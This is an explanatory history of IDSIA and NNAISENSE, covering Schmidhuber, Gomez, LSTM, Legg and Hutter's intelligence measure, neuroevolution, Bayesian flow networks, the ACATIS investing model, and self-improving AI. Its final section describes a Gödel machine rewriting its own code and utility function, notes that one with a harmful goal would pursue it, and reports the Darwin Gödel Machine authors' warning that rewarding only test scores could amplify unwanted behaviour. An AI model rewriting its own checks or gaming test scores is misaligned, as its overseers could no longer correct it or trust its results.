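# NNAISENSE and IDSIA: Jürgen Schmidhuber, Faustino Gomez and the pursuit of AGI

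## IDSIA: the institute, its directors and the researchers it trained

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist born in Munich in 1963, has spent much of his career at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA, from its Italian initials), a public research institute in Lugano, in the Italian-speaking south of Switzerland. The computer scientist Faustino Gomez worked with him there on methods for training neural networks. In 2014 the two of them and three colleagues founded NNAISENSE, a separate private company. Schmidhuber held posts at both the institute and the company and pursued the same ambition at each. According to CERN's speaker biography, *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*, NNAISENSE aimed to build the first practical general-purpose AI, and Schmidhuber has wanted since he was about 15 to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire.

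That general-purpose AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It could learn and perform most intellectual tasks, whereas a chess program performs only one. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Schmidhuber's approach to both relies on neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units in layers, with an adjustable number (a weight) on each connection. Training a network means showing it many examples and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. In reinforcement learning, the program has no correct answers to copy and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, is a neural network with gated memory cells that can retain information over long sequences, such as the sounds of a spoken sentence.

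### From a private foundation to two universities

Angelo Dalle Molle (1908–2002) was an Italian businessman and philanthropist with an early interest in electric cars. According to USI (2023), his nephew told guests at IDSIA's 35th anniversary that Dalle Molle was thinking about car sharing in the second half of the 1960s and soon afterwards spent a billion lire on computers for the family business. He set up a foundation in Switzerland to fund what USI describes as creative research free of university bureaucracy. Its first institute, ISSCO, opened in Lugano in 1972 to study meaning and cognition and moved to Geneva four years later. IDSIA followed in Lugano, in 1987 according to the Dalle Molle Foundation's *Angello Dalle Molle* and in 1988 according to the institute itself. Idiap opened in Martigny in 1991. Carlo Lepori, an early director of IDSIA, recalled that Dalle Molle wanted machines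 to learn to understand people, so that people would not have to talk to computers in binary code.

Public money and the foundation both supported the institute in its first years, but by 1993 its survival was in doubt. Mauro Martinoni, an official in the education department of the canton of Ticino, had just taken on the project of creating a university there, and his brief included a visit to IDSIA. He recalled at the anniversary that the institute was well regarded in the rest of Switzerland but not in Ticino, and that the idea was to close it. Meeting Lepori and a colleague, Luca Maria Gambardella, gave him some hope for it. About ten years after its founding, IDSIA became secure as an affiliate of two new institutions, the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) and SUPSI, the region's university of applied sciences. This kept the institute alive, although Dalle Molle had wanted his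 researchers to be independent of universities. Mauro Dell'Ambrogio, a former Swiss state secretary for research, called the double affiliation unique in Switzerland.

### The director and the scientific directors

Director and scientific director were different posts at IDSIA, but many accounts call Schmidhuber simply "the director of IDSIA". *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, the staff profile at KAUST, his Saudi university, gives his title as "Director" in the biography and as "Scientific Director", from 1995, in the list of positions. Even USI, in its anniversary report, named Lepori, Gambardella and Schmidhuber together as former directors.

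Gambardella had led the institute for 25 years when Andrea Rizzoli succeeded him in December 2020, according to USI (2021), so he must have started in about 1995, the year Schmidhuber became scientific director. The two men served together for a quarter of a century. USI introduced Schmidhuber as the institute's scientific director in 2014, and its *Google adopts Swiss-made voice recognition technology* named Gambardella as director in 2015. Lepori presumably led the institute before 1995, since he was one of the two people Martinoni met in 1993.

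Rizzoli, an engineer from the Milan Polytechnic who had long worked at IDSIA, now heads the institute. Cesare Alippi, Schmidhuber and Marco Zaffalon support him as scientific directors. Alippi was new to the role in September 2023, when he gave his inaugural lecture at the anniversary. SUPSI still lists all four in the same posts.

IDSIA had about 80 researchers in March 2021 and 130 staff in September 2023, though the later figure may also count people who do no research. The Dalle Molle Foundation no longer funds it. Money comes from the canton through the two universities, from the Swiss National Science Foundation, from the innovation agency Innosuisse, from European programmes and from companies, among them UBS, Novartis and Mastercard. SUPSI gives six research areas:

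- machine learning
- control of industrial processes and energy networks
- language processing and information retrieval
- geometry and computer vision
- robotics
- theory and algorithms

Most of this research has little to do with AGI. In Deloitte's *The AI train is moving fast*, Zaffalon adds probability, statistics and causal inference to the list. Rizzoli told an interviewer in 2021 that neural networks cannot explain how they reach a result, and that IDSIA's researchers were therefore moving towards Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from what is known about causes. Gambardella's best-known research is on ant colony optimisation, a search method in which simulated ants mark good routes for others to follow. The AGI tradition at IDSIA belongs to Schmidhuber's group and its former members.

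### Hochreiter, Graves and Wierstra

LSTM, the invention for which IDSIA is best known, began in Germany. Sepp Hochreiter did the groundwork in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, supervised by Schmidhuber, who was then also in Munich. Greater Zurich Area (2021), a regional promotion agency, credits IDSIA with both inventing and developing LSTM, but only the credit for developing it holds without qualification.

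The thesis dealt with networks that read a sequence one step at a time. To learn how much an early step contributed to a late mistake, such a network passes an error signal backwards through every step in between, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps, and the network learns nothing about the distant past. An LSTM cell keeps the factor close to one by carrying its content forward unchanged unless a gate changes it. Schmidhuber had moved to Lugano by the time the main LSTM paper appeared in 1997. In 2000 he, Felix Gers and Fred Cummins gave LSTM the form that became standard. Hochreiter stayed in Munich for his doctorate, later worked in Berlin and at Boulder, Colorado, and then went to Linz in Austria, where he has led the Institute for Machine Learning since 2018. He became an adviser to NNAISENSE,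 but he trained with Schmidhuber in Munich, not at IDSIA.

Alex Graves did his doctoral research at IDSIA in Lugano under Schmidhuber and finished in 2008, although his degree, too, came from Munich, where Schmidhuber also taught from 2004 to 2009. His main contribution at IDSIA, made with Santiago Fernández, Gomez and Schmidhuber in 2006, was connectionist temporal classification, a way to train a network on recordings when nobody has marked which slice of sound belongs to which letter. For each slice, the network gives probabilities for each letter and for a blank. The method adds up the probabilities of all the slice-by-slice readings that reduce to the correct transcript, and training raises that total. LSTM networks trained this way won handwriting contests in 2009, and Google adopted LSTM for voice search in 2015. Graves went on to Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto and then to DeepMind,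 the London AI company that Google now owns, where he built networks that learn to read from and write to an external memory. He later worked on Bayesian flow networks with Gomez at NNAISENSE, and is now at InstaDeep.

Daan Wierstra trained in the same group. In the late 2000s he worked with Schmidhuber and Tom Schaul on natural evolution strategies, which keep a probability distribution over candidate solutions and repeatedly shift it towards the candidates that score best. Wierstra and Schaul both moved to DeepMind.

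### Hutter, Legg and a formula for intelligence

Marcus Hutter, a German with a doctorate in particle physics, joined Schmidhuber's group in 2000 and began publishing a mathematical theory of the ideal intelligent agent, which he named AIXI. Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had written a master's thesis on the mathematics of prediction, came to IDSIA to do a doctorate in Schmidhuber's group, with Hutter as his supervisor. Legg completed his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. By then Hutter had moved to the Australian National University; he later became a senior researcher at DeepMind.

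Legg and Hutter worked together to try to define intelligence precisely for any machine. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they reviewed psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

The agent, $\pi$, is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, $\mu$, responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is given goals only through the reward, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog that cannot follow an explanation. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. A more capable agent would also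 notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

An agent's score in a single environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$, is the total reward it can expect there. Researchers often keep such totals finite by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan, and some tasks will always require planning further ahead than that. Legg and Hutter instead allowed only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.

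That leaves the problem of combining the scores. The two authors included every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally, and simpler ones count for more. The measure of simplicity is $K(\mu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and every extra bit halves the weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

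Here $E$ is the set of admissible environments and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. An environment with a 20-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 30-bit description. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in all the others. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

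Legg and Hutter justified the weighting by Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests reward the simple answer, so the measure should too. Hutter's AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No program can compute $K$ in general, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact $\Upsilon$.

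After leaving Lugano, Legg returned to this difficulty with Veness in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward, and developed a prototype that scored agents on a sample of environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) identifies a more basic problem, the weighting of environments. It supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has force, because the weights largely determine an agent's score. They also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language alters $K$ by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable choices. But $K$ is in an exponent, so 20 extra bits cut an environment's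 weight about a millionfold, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. The informal definition, which stresses breadth, is easier to defend than the numerical scores.

### Was DeepMind an IDSIA spin-off?

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about 500 million dollars, and people in Lugano have claimed some of the credit for the company ever since. Greater Zurich Area (2026) calls IDSIA "the birthplace of DeepMind" and says many of the technologies behind the company came from there. *The Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence (IDSIA) R&D Center*, a directory entry on femtech.health, calls DeepMind a "spin-off" but cites no evidence.

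DeepMind is not an IDSIA spin-off in the usual sense of a company that an institution's own people set up to exploit its research, often with the institution as shareholder or licensor. Only one of its three founders, Legg, came from IDSIA. After his doctorate he held a research post in finance at USI and then went to University College London, where in 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, who had just taken a doctorate there on the neuroscience of memory. They founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman.

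The institute's own statements are more careful than the promoters'. IDSIA's *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind* describes Legg as "one of the founders" and Wierstra as the company's fourth member, and mentions no shareholding or licence. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) counts four people from Schmidhuber's group at DeepMind: Legg, Graves, Wierstra and Schaul. That is a large number from one small group for a company then just over three years old, and it makes IDSIA an important source of DeepMind's early talent.

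The claim about technologies is harder to check, because Greater Zurich Area does not specify which of DeepMind's technologies it means, and neural networks and reinforcement learning were widely known by 2010. Credit for several of the group's ideas is also disputed. But Graves certainly took his knowledge of LSTM to London, and the group also influenced researchers it had not trained. Andrew Ng, who then directed Stanford's AI laboratory and led a deep learning project at Google, told USI that the group's work on running neural networks on graphics chips had substantially influenced his own.

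### Schmidhuber's move to Saudi Arabia

In 2021 a Saudi university, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), made Schmidhuber director of its AI Initiative. KAUST announced the appointment on 2 September, with a start date of 1 October. It said his first tasks would be to recruit professors and students, develop teaching and entrepreneurship, and deal with Saudi companies and public bodies. Bernard Ghanem was his deputy.

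Three years later the university launched a Center of Excellence for Generative AI, with Ghanem, now named first, as chair and Schmidhuber as co-chair (KAUST, 2024). Schmidhuber is still co-chair and is also a professor of computer science. Other sources confuse his current title with his older post because KAUST still lists that post among his positions, with the year 2021 and no end date.

Schmidhuber remains one of IDSIA's three scientific directors, and USI, the university in Lugano, now lists him as an adjunct professor. He gave up only the full professorship he had held there since 2009. In 2021 KAUST described him as "most recently" scientific director of IDSIA and professor at USI, as though both jobs were over.

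## NNAISENSE and Faustino Gomez: from general-purpose AI to an investment model

Schmidhuber had worked at IDSIA for almost 20 years when he started NNAISENSE (pronounced like "nascence") with his colleagues Gomez, Jan Koutník, Jonathan Masci and Bas Steunebrink. The company opened in September 2014, a few blocks from the university in Lugano. Gomez became chief executive and Schmidhuber became president. Schmidhuber later gave up the presidency but remained chief scientist.

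In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget* described Schmidhuber's four partners as his former students, which is wrong at least for Gomez, who came to Lugano with a doctorate from Texas. Startupticker.ch's *Alma Mundi Ventures invests in AI startup Nnaisense* calls them former IDSIA researchers, which is true of all four. Masci had just finished his doctorate at the institute. He became NNAISENSE's chief scientist for deep learning but, according to The Org's *Jonathan Masci*, also held a research post at USI until November 2016. Steunebrink was Director of Artificial General Intelligence.

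### Contracts as lessons

In an early description of itself, published in DataCareer's *NNAISENSE*, the company gave its "ultimate goal" as "marketing general-purpose AIs". Until then it would support itself with industrial contracts, which were also meant to advance that goal. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Schmidhuber's team wanted its AI to handle a growing range of tasks and so take on more work. Under this plan, the company would choose contracts partly for what its AI could learn from them. A system trained to control a steel furnace might have learned something about slow reactions and unreliable sensors, and so need less training for a glassmaker. If one system kept such knowledge from job to job, it would become steadily more general.

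Schmidhuber thought a small team like his could reach AGI, since it already had many of the basic pieces. "You want an AI that can make an iPhone," he said. Gomez ran the company but did not necessarily share these views.

A fairly simple experiment could show knowledge carrying over from one task to another. One copy of the system learns an old task and then a new one, while a second copy learns only the new one. If knowledge carries over, the first copy should need less practice on the new task. NNAISENSE appears never to have published such a result. The closest example is a project with the carmaker Audi, which the company demonstrated at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016. A network learned by reinforcement learning to park a simulated model car from raw camera images. The engineers then moved the trained network into a real model car, where it controlled the steering,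 accelerator and brakes and parked from any starting position. Moving from a simulator to a physical machine is difficult because the simulator is never quite accurate, but the project didn't test transfer between tasks, since the task was parking both times.

NNAISENSE later applied the term AGI to a product, the Adaptive Rational Core. This control system was supposed to learn step by step and reconfigure whole factories without long stoppages. A notice from Greater Zurich Area repeated the company's description of it as the world's first AGI solution, and Steunebrink spoke of a move from narrow AI to "applied AGI". A system that could run many kinds of factory would be broader than most industrial software, but it would still be far from able to do most intellectual tasks. The notice reported no test of the system, and it equated LSTM with developmental robotics, a different field.

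### Money, staff and clients

NNAISENSE's first known outside investor was Alma Mundi Ventures, a Spanish fund that put between $500,000 and $5 million into each company it backed. Startupticker.ch reported the investment in early 2017, and Bloomberg Businessweek put it at a few million dollars. A German technology group invested in December 2018, according to the news list in Startup.ch's company profile. femtech.health's *NNAISENSE Company* counts six investors and dates a further round to 18 December 2019. The directory may have the year wrong, since that date is almost exactly a year after the German investment.

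The company had 25 employees in 2018, and The Org's *NNAISENSE* lists it as having 11 to 50. The company does not seem to have published its revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether its contracts ever covered the cost of the research.

Audi and ACATIS, a Frankfurt fund manager, were clients by early 2017. By about 2019 the company also listed steel and glass production, 3D printing, robotics and renewable energy among its fields. That year it showed a project with the German automation company Festo at the Hannover trade fair, in which a system learned to manipulate objects with a soft robotic hand. Schmidhuber also spoke of a powerful medical technology but would not name the customer or describe the system, and said the company might never disclose it. Such secrecy is normal in contract work, but it makes most of what NNAISENSE did for industry impossible to assess, including whether its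 systems carried anything over from one client to another.

### Gomez and the evolution of neural networks

Gomez earned his doctorate in AI at the University of Texas at Austin in 2003 and joined IDSIA soon afterwards, first as a postdoctoral and then as a senior researcher. Machine Design's *Faustino Gomez* credits him with more than 50 papers. He specialised in neuroevolution, which finds a neural network's weights by selecting and varying many candidates, without computing gradients (the directions in which to adjust each weight to reduce the error).

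Neuroevolution is one way to do reinforcement learning. Many other methods estimate how much future reward to expect from each situation. That is hard when there are endlessly many situations, and harder when the program's sensors detect only part of the situation. Neuroevolution instead lets each candidate network control the system for a while, scores the result and breeds new networks from the best. Networks with memory can be evolved in the same way. This doesn't require sending an error signal backwards through time, so it avoids the fading-signal problem that LSTM was designed to solve.

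At Texas, Gomez had worked on a method called Enforced SubPopulations, which evolves the neurons of a network in separate groups and assembles a network by taking one neuron from each. He and Risto Miikkulainen applied it to the control of a rocket without fins. At IDSIA he took the division further. Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008), in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*, introduced CoSyNE, which gives every single weight a group of its own. Take a network with six connections and 20 candidate values for each:

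1. The program creates six subpopulations, one per connection, and fills each with 20 random numbers.
2. It builds 20 networks. The first uses the first number from every subpopulation, the second uses the second number, and so on.
3. Each network attempts the task and receives a score, which also becomes the score of the six numbers in it.
4. The best quarter, five networks, become parents. The program mixes their weights, changes some at random, and puts the offspring's numbers in place of the worst ones in each subpopulation.
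5. It shuffles the numbers within each subpopulation, so that most of them meet new partners, and returns to step 2.

Without the last step, CoSyNE would be an ordinary evolutionary method that breeds whole networks. In such a method a useful weight that happens to sit in a bad network disappears with it, and a useless one survives if its partners are good. Shuffling gives the useful weight another chance. It also breaks up good combinations, so the paper offers a rule under which a number is more likely to move if it has a low score:

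$$p = 1 - \sqrt[n]{\frac{f - f_{\min}}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}}$$

Here $f$ is the number's score, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in its subpopulation, and $n$ is the number of weights. The probability of moving falls from 1 for the worst number to 0 for the best, and the root sharply lowers it for the numbers in between. With six weights, a number exactly halfway between worst and best moves only about 11% of the time, and with more weights it moves even less often. In their experiments, Gomez and colleagues used a cruder rule, shuffling everything except the new offspring, and found that it worked well.

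They had another explanation for why splitting up the solution helps. On an artificial problem with 128 dimensions and many equally valid answers, they compared evolution with one, eight and 64 separately evolving parts. The more parts there were, the more slowly the candidates settled on the same answer. Settling slowly keeps more routes to a good solution open.

The main test was double-pole balancing. Two poles of different lengths stand on hinges on a cart, and the network must keep both upright by pushing the cart left or right. The task gets harder as the poles become closer in length. It also gets harder if the network receives only positions and not speeds, because it then needs a memory of earlier positions to determine which way a pole is falling. Gomez and colleagues compared CoSyNE with methods that estimate future reward, methods that adjust the controller directly, and other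 evolutionary methods. They found CoSyNE significantly more efficient and powerful on the hard versions. The comparison was broad, but CoSyNE's inventors ran it, and pole balancing needs only a small network. The result gives little reason to expect the same advantage in networks with millions of weights, where random changes rarely help.

NNAISENSE turned this line of research into a software library, EvoTorch. Startupticker.ch called it the most advanced evolutionary library in the world when announcing its launch in August 2022. EvoTorch offers tools for evolutionary search, learning and planning, according to Craft's *NNAISENSE*, and runs on PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks. Evolution suits modern hardware because candidates can be scored independently, so many computers can test them at once.

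The company's best-known technical success came earlier, in the "Learning to Run" contest at NIPS in 2017. Entrants had to make a simulated human body run through a virtual obstacle course as fast as possible. Most early attempts fell over. NNAISENSE's runner reached 4.6 metres per second, ahead of a Chinese team's 4.2, and beat 441 other entrants to win a computer worth $70,000. "It was important to show what we could do," Koutník told Bloomberg Businessweek. The win showed that a small company could beat much larger ones at a difficult control problem. But the contest was in deep reinforcement learning, so the win is not evidence for CoSyNE, or that the system could do anything besides run.

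### Bayesian flow networks

The technology that ACATIS eventually bought came from a different line of research. Alex Graves, who had trained at IDSIA, worked with Gomez and two colleagues at NNAISENSE on generative models, programs that learn from examples and produce new data of the same kind. *Bayesian Flow Networks* (Graves, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) proposed a model that starts with a vague probability distribution and sharpens it step by step.

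Suppose the data are a picture and each pixel has a brightness between −1 and 1. For every pixel the model stores a mean $\mu$, which is the current estimate, and a precision $\rho$, which is one divided by the variance and grows as the estimate becomes more certain. It then receives a noisy reading $y$ of the true brightness. The reading has a known accuracy $\alpha$, and Bayes' rule gives the new values:

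$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + \alpha, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{\rho\mu + \alpha y}{\rho + \alpha}$$

The new mean is a weighted average of the old estimate and the reading. Every pixel starts with $\mu = 0$ and $\rho = 1$. If the first reading is $y = 0.8$ with accuracy $\alpha = 3$, the precision rises to 4 and the mean moves to $(0 + 2.4)/4 = 0.6$. The estimate moves three quarters of the way to the reading because the reading is three times as precise as the starting guess. If a second reading of 0.7 has accuracy 4, the precision rises to 8 and the mean to 0.65. Each new reading moves the estimate less as the precision grows.

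This arithmetic treats every pixel separately. It cannot use the fact that a dark pixel in the middle of a bright sky is probably noise. That is the neural network's job. It takes in the means and the precision for the whole picture, along with how far the process has got, and outputs a second set of predictions that draws on all the pixels together. In training, the network is penalised for the squared distance between its prediction $\hat{x}$ and the real picture $x$:

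$$\text{loss} = \frac{\alpha(t)}{2}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

averaged over random moments $t$. The accuracy rate $\alpha(t)$ rises during the process, so a given error costs more near the end, when the evidence is good. The total also measures how many bits it would take to send the picture to somebody who has the same network, which makes training the model equivalent to training it to compress data.

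When the program generates a new picture, it has no real one to take readings from, so it adds noise to the network's own prediction, feeds the result back as the next reading and repeats. Early readings are very noisy and settle only the broad outline, and later ones fill in the detail.

Diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, also turn noise into a finished picture in steps. Their networks work on a noisy version of the data, whereas a Bayesian flow network works on the parameters of a distribution. This difference matters less for pictures, where the two methods have very similar training losses, than for text. A diffusion process that works directly on text has to swap whole symbols, because one letter cannot change gradually into another. A Bayesian flow network can instead adjust probabilities smoothly, for example by raising the chance that the next letter is "b"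 from 10% to 12%.

In the experiments, Graves and colleagues got competitive results on two standard sets of small images and beat all known discrete diffusion models at modelling text one character at a time. However, they describe autoregressive models, which predict one piece of text after another, as the state of the art for language. They also suggest that the less noisy inputs could speed up learning on large datasets, but they did not test this.

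### The Large Investing Model and the sale to ACATIS

ACATIS had been NNAISENSE's client for most of the company's existence. It first put AI to practical use in 2016, and its interview *Crash Prognosen sind nicht möglich* dates its first AI-run global equity fund to 2017. In 2018, NNAISENSE hoped that Quantenstein, an AI stock trader developed with a finance company, probably ACATIS, would pay for its future research.

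ACATIS, NNAISENSE's client, bought the whole company on 2 October 2025 but gave no price in its announcement (ACATIS, 2025). The purchase gave ACATIS exclusive access to the Large Investing Model and the exclusive right to develop it. ACATIS credits the underlying technology to Graves and NNAISENSE without naming it, but the description fits Bayesian flow networks. ACATIS does not control that method, because Graves and his co-authors had published the mathematics, the code and trained models two years earlier.

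NNAISENSE stayed in Lugano and now develops the investment model only for ACATIS. Gomez remained chief executive. In the announcement, he welcomed the chance to apply the company's "fundamental AI research" directly to portfolio management and did not mention AGI.

The model generates thousands of possible market scenarios, each covering many investments at once. Florian Trifterer, a partner at NNAISENSE, told an investment conference that it does this because single forecasts and the usual bell curves describe markets badly (reported in ACATIS, 2026). Suppose two shares each have a 10% chance of a steep fall. If the falls are independent, both shares drop together 1% of the time. If the same event causes both falls, they drop together 10% of the time, and owning both offers no protection. A second program, an optimiser, uses the scenarios to find the portfolio with the best return for its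 risk.

The first public product to use the model is a retirement fund, the ACATIS Altersvorsorgedepot UCITS ETF, which began trading in Frankfurt on 8 May 2026. ACATIS's *Clever vorsorgen* (2026) describes how it works. The AI selects about 50 shares from the 300 to 350 that human managers have already picked for the firm's other funds, gives each between 0.5% and 5% of the money, and revises the selection every three months. The mix of industries follows the MSCI World index, which the fund tries to beat, and people decide the mix of countries. ACATIS supplied €10 million to start the fund.

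Each share in the fund cost €25 at launch. On 24 September 2026 the price was €24.97, according to Trackinsight's *ACATIS Altersvorsorgedepot UCITS ETF*, so the first investors had roughly broken even. The same page shows a gain of 1.97% for the year, presumably measured from a lower price soon after launch. The fund held €15 million, much of which may still have been ACATIS's own starting money.

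Four and a half months are far too short to judge an investment model. Even a longer record would not be enough by itself, because the fund could beat the index thanks to the managers who chose the list of 350 shares. A fairer test would compare the AI's 50 shares with an equal investment in the whole list, but ACATIS does not appear to have published this comparison.

The fund that NNAISENSE was planning at the time of the sale would reveal more about the model, because its returns would depend mainly on whether the model had picked the right shares. The fund was to be market-neutral, buying some shares and betting against others so that a general rise or fall in the market largely cancelled out. ACATIS does not appear to have launched it.

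## Self-improving AI and Schmidhuber's case against fearing it

NNAISENSE's technology now selects shares, but Schmidhuber has kept working on the self-improving machine he imagined as a teenager. According to his *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), he began with his diploma thesis, which used simulated evolution to breed programs and then to improve the breeding method itself. Sixteen years later, at IDSIA, he designed a machine that would change its own code only after proving the change worthwhile. He also thinks people have little to fear from the superintelligence such machines might become.

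### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named his design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine runs two programs side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and any ordinary learning method will do for a start. Meanwhile a proof searcher looks for better code. It reasons from axioms, which are statements in formal logic that describe:

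- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- the machine's own starting code
- whatever its designers know about the environment, which may be no more than a range of probabilities
- the utility function, which defines success

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, since it is possible to write programs that print their own code. Success usually means the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

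$$u(s, Env) = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\ \Big|\ s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the machine's present state, including its code, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $t$ is the present step and $T$ is the last. Time spent on proofs reduces the machine's total reward if it could have earned reward in that time.

The searcher writes a candidate program and tries to prove one particular statement about it:

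$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

The moment $t_1$ is slightly in the future, because checking a proof takes time. If the proof succeeds before $t_1$, the machine hands control to the new program, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the new one is better by the old one's standard.

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The alternative to switching is to keep searching, with the chance of finding something better later, so a small improvement can't block a larger one that the machine has reason to expect. Suppose a candidate would earn 110 units of reward. If continuing to search is worth 105, the machine switches. If it is worth 120, because a much better rewrite is probably close, there is no valid proof that switching is better, and the search goes on even if the candidate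 would easily beat the present code.

The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the first proof searcher, and the machine may never find a rewrite. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the utility function is a good one, so a Gödel machine with a harmful goal would improve itself to pursue that goal.

Finding the proofs is the practical obstacle. The initial proof searcher runs programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a much smaller share of its time. Suppose the programming language has 10 instructions and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 20 instructions long. That program gets one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps and the computer performs a billion steps a second, the search could take about three million years. Schmidhuber proved that his search is at most a constant factor slower than any other, but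 in this example that factor is $10^{20}$.

Schmidhuber replied that some proofs should be easy. The machine only has to show which option is better, not by how much, and doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change. He argued that people could not do much about improvements that nobody can prove, either. This is his weakest answer, because engineers routinely improve software by testing it, without proofs.

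### Testing instead of proving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a self-improving system on that principle. They worked in Canada and at the company Sakana AI, not in Schmidhuber's group. They thought that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven to help, because their effects depend on details that nobody can state as axioms. For example, a new testing tool may help in one setup and confuse the system in another.

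Their system improves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read, edit and run code. The software changes and the model stays the same. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
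3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system. In one, the agent that wrote the changes never improved, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent, and one bad change made later improvements harder. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model not used in the search. With that model, the evolved software solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks and the original software solved 19.0%.

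The system is still much less free to change itself than a Gödel machine, because it cannot alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues ran it in isolation with strict time limits and found no harmful behaviour, but they warned that a loop that rewards only test scores could amplify unwanted behaviour from one generation to the next.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues at KAUST (2025) looked for a better way to choose parents. They found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become, so they judged each agent by its descendants' results as well as its own. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 coding tests but its descendants pass only 8 of 30, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 21 of 30. The combined success rate is 35% for A and its descendants and 62.5% for B and its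 descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually develop B further, although A scores higher on its own.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, this raised the score from 40% to 56.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same score and reached 53.3%, only two tasks fewer, but needed more than twice as much computing time. In a larger run on all 500 tasks of the human-checked version of SWE-bench, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On other tasks the search had not used, the improved agent solved 40.1% and its ancestor 34.8%, so it had not merely adapted to the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored 78.3% on the same 60 tasks.

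Wang and colleagues also proved that knowing exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be is enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions. But the theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that each test can start afresh and that only the final agent matters. The original 2003 machine has only one lifetime, and every proof uses up part of it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also has only estimates of how good the best descendants would be, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

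AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### Curious machines and their goals

Schmidhuber expects the most capable AIs to be curious. Artificial curiosity means rewarding a learner for finding data that its model of the world predicted poorly or that improves the model. He has worked on it since 1990, and told the consulting firm BCG in 2017 that he was proud of understanding what curiosity is and how to build it. He also claims his 1990 design anticipated a well-known later method in which two networks train against each other.

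Rewarding surprise alone has a flaw. A television showing random static is always surprising, so the learner might watch it for ever. Schmidhuber's later versions reward progress in understanding:

$$r = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}$$

$L$ is the number of bits the learner needs to describe what it has observed, measured before and after its model improves. If the learner finds a pattern that shortens a description from 1,000 bits to 300, its reward is 700. It gets no reward for static, which no pattern can shorten, or for a familiar pattern, which it has already used to shorten the description. The learner gets the most reward by moving on to things it doesn't yet understand but can learn, much as a scientist or a child does.

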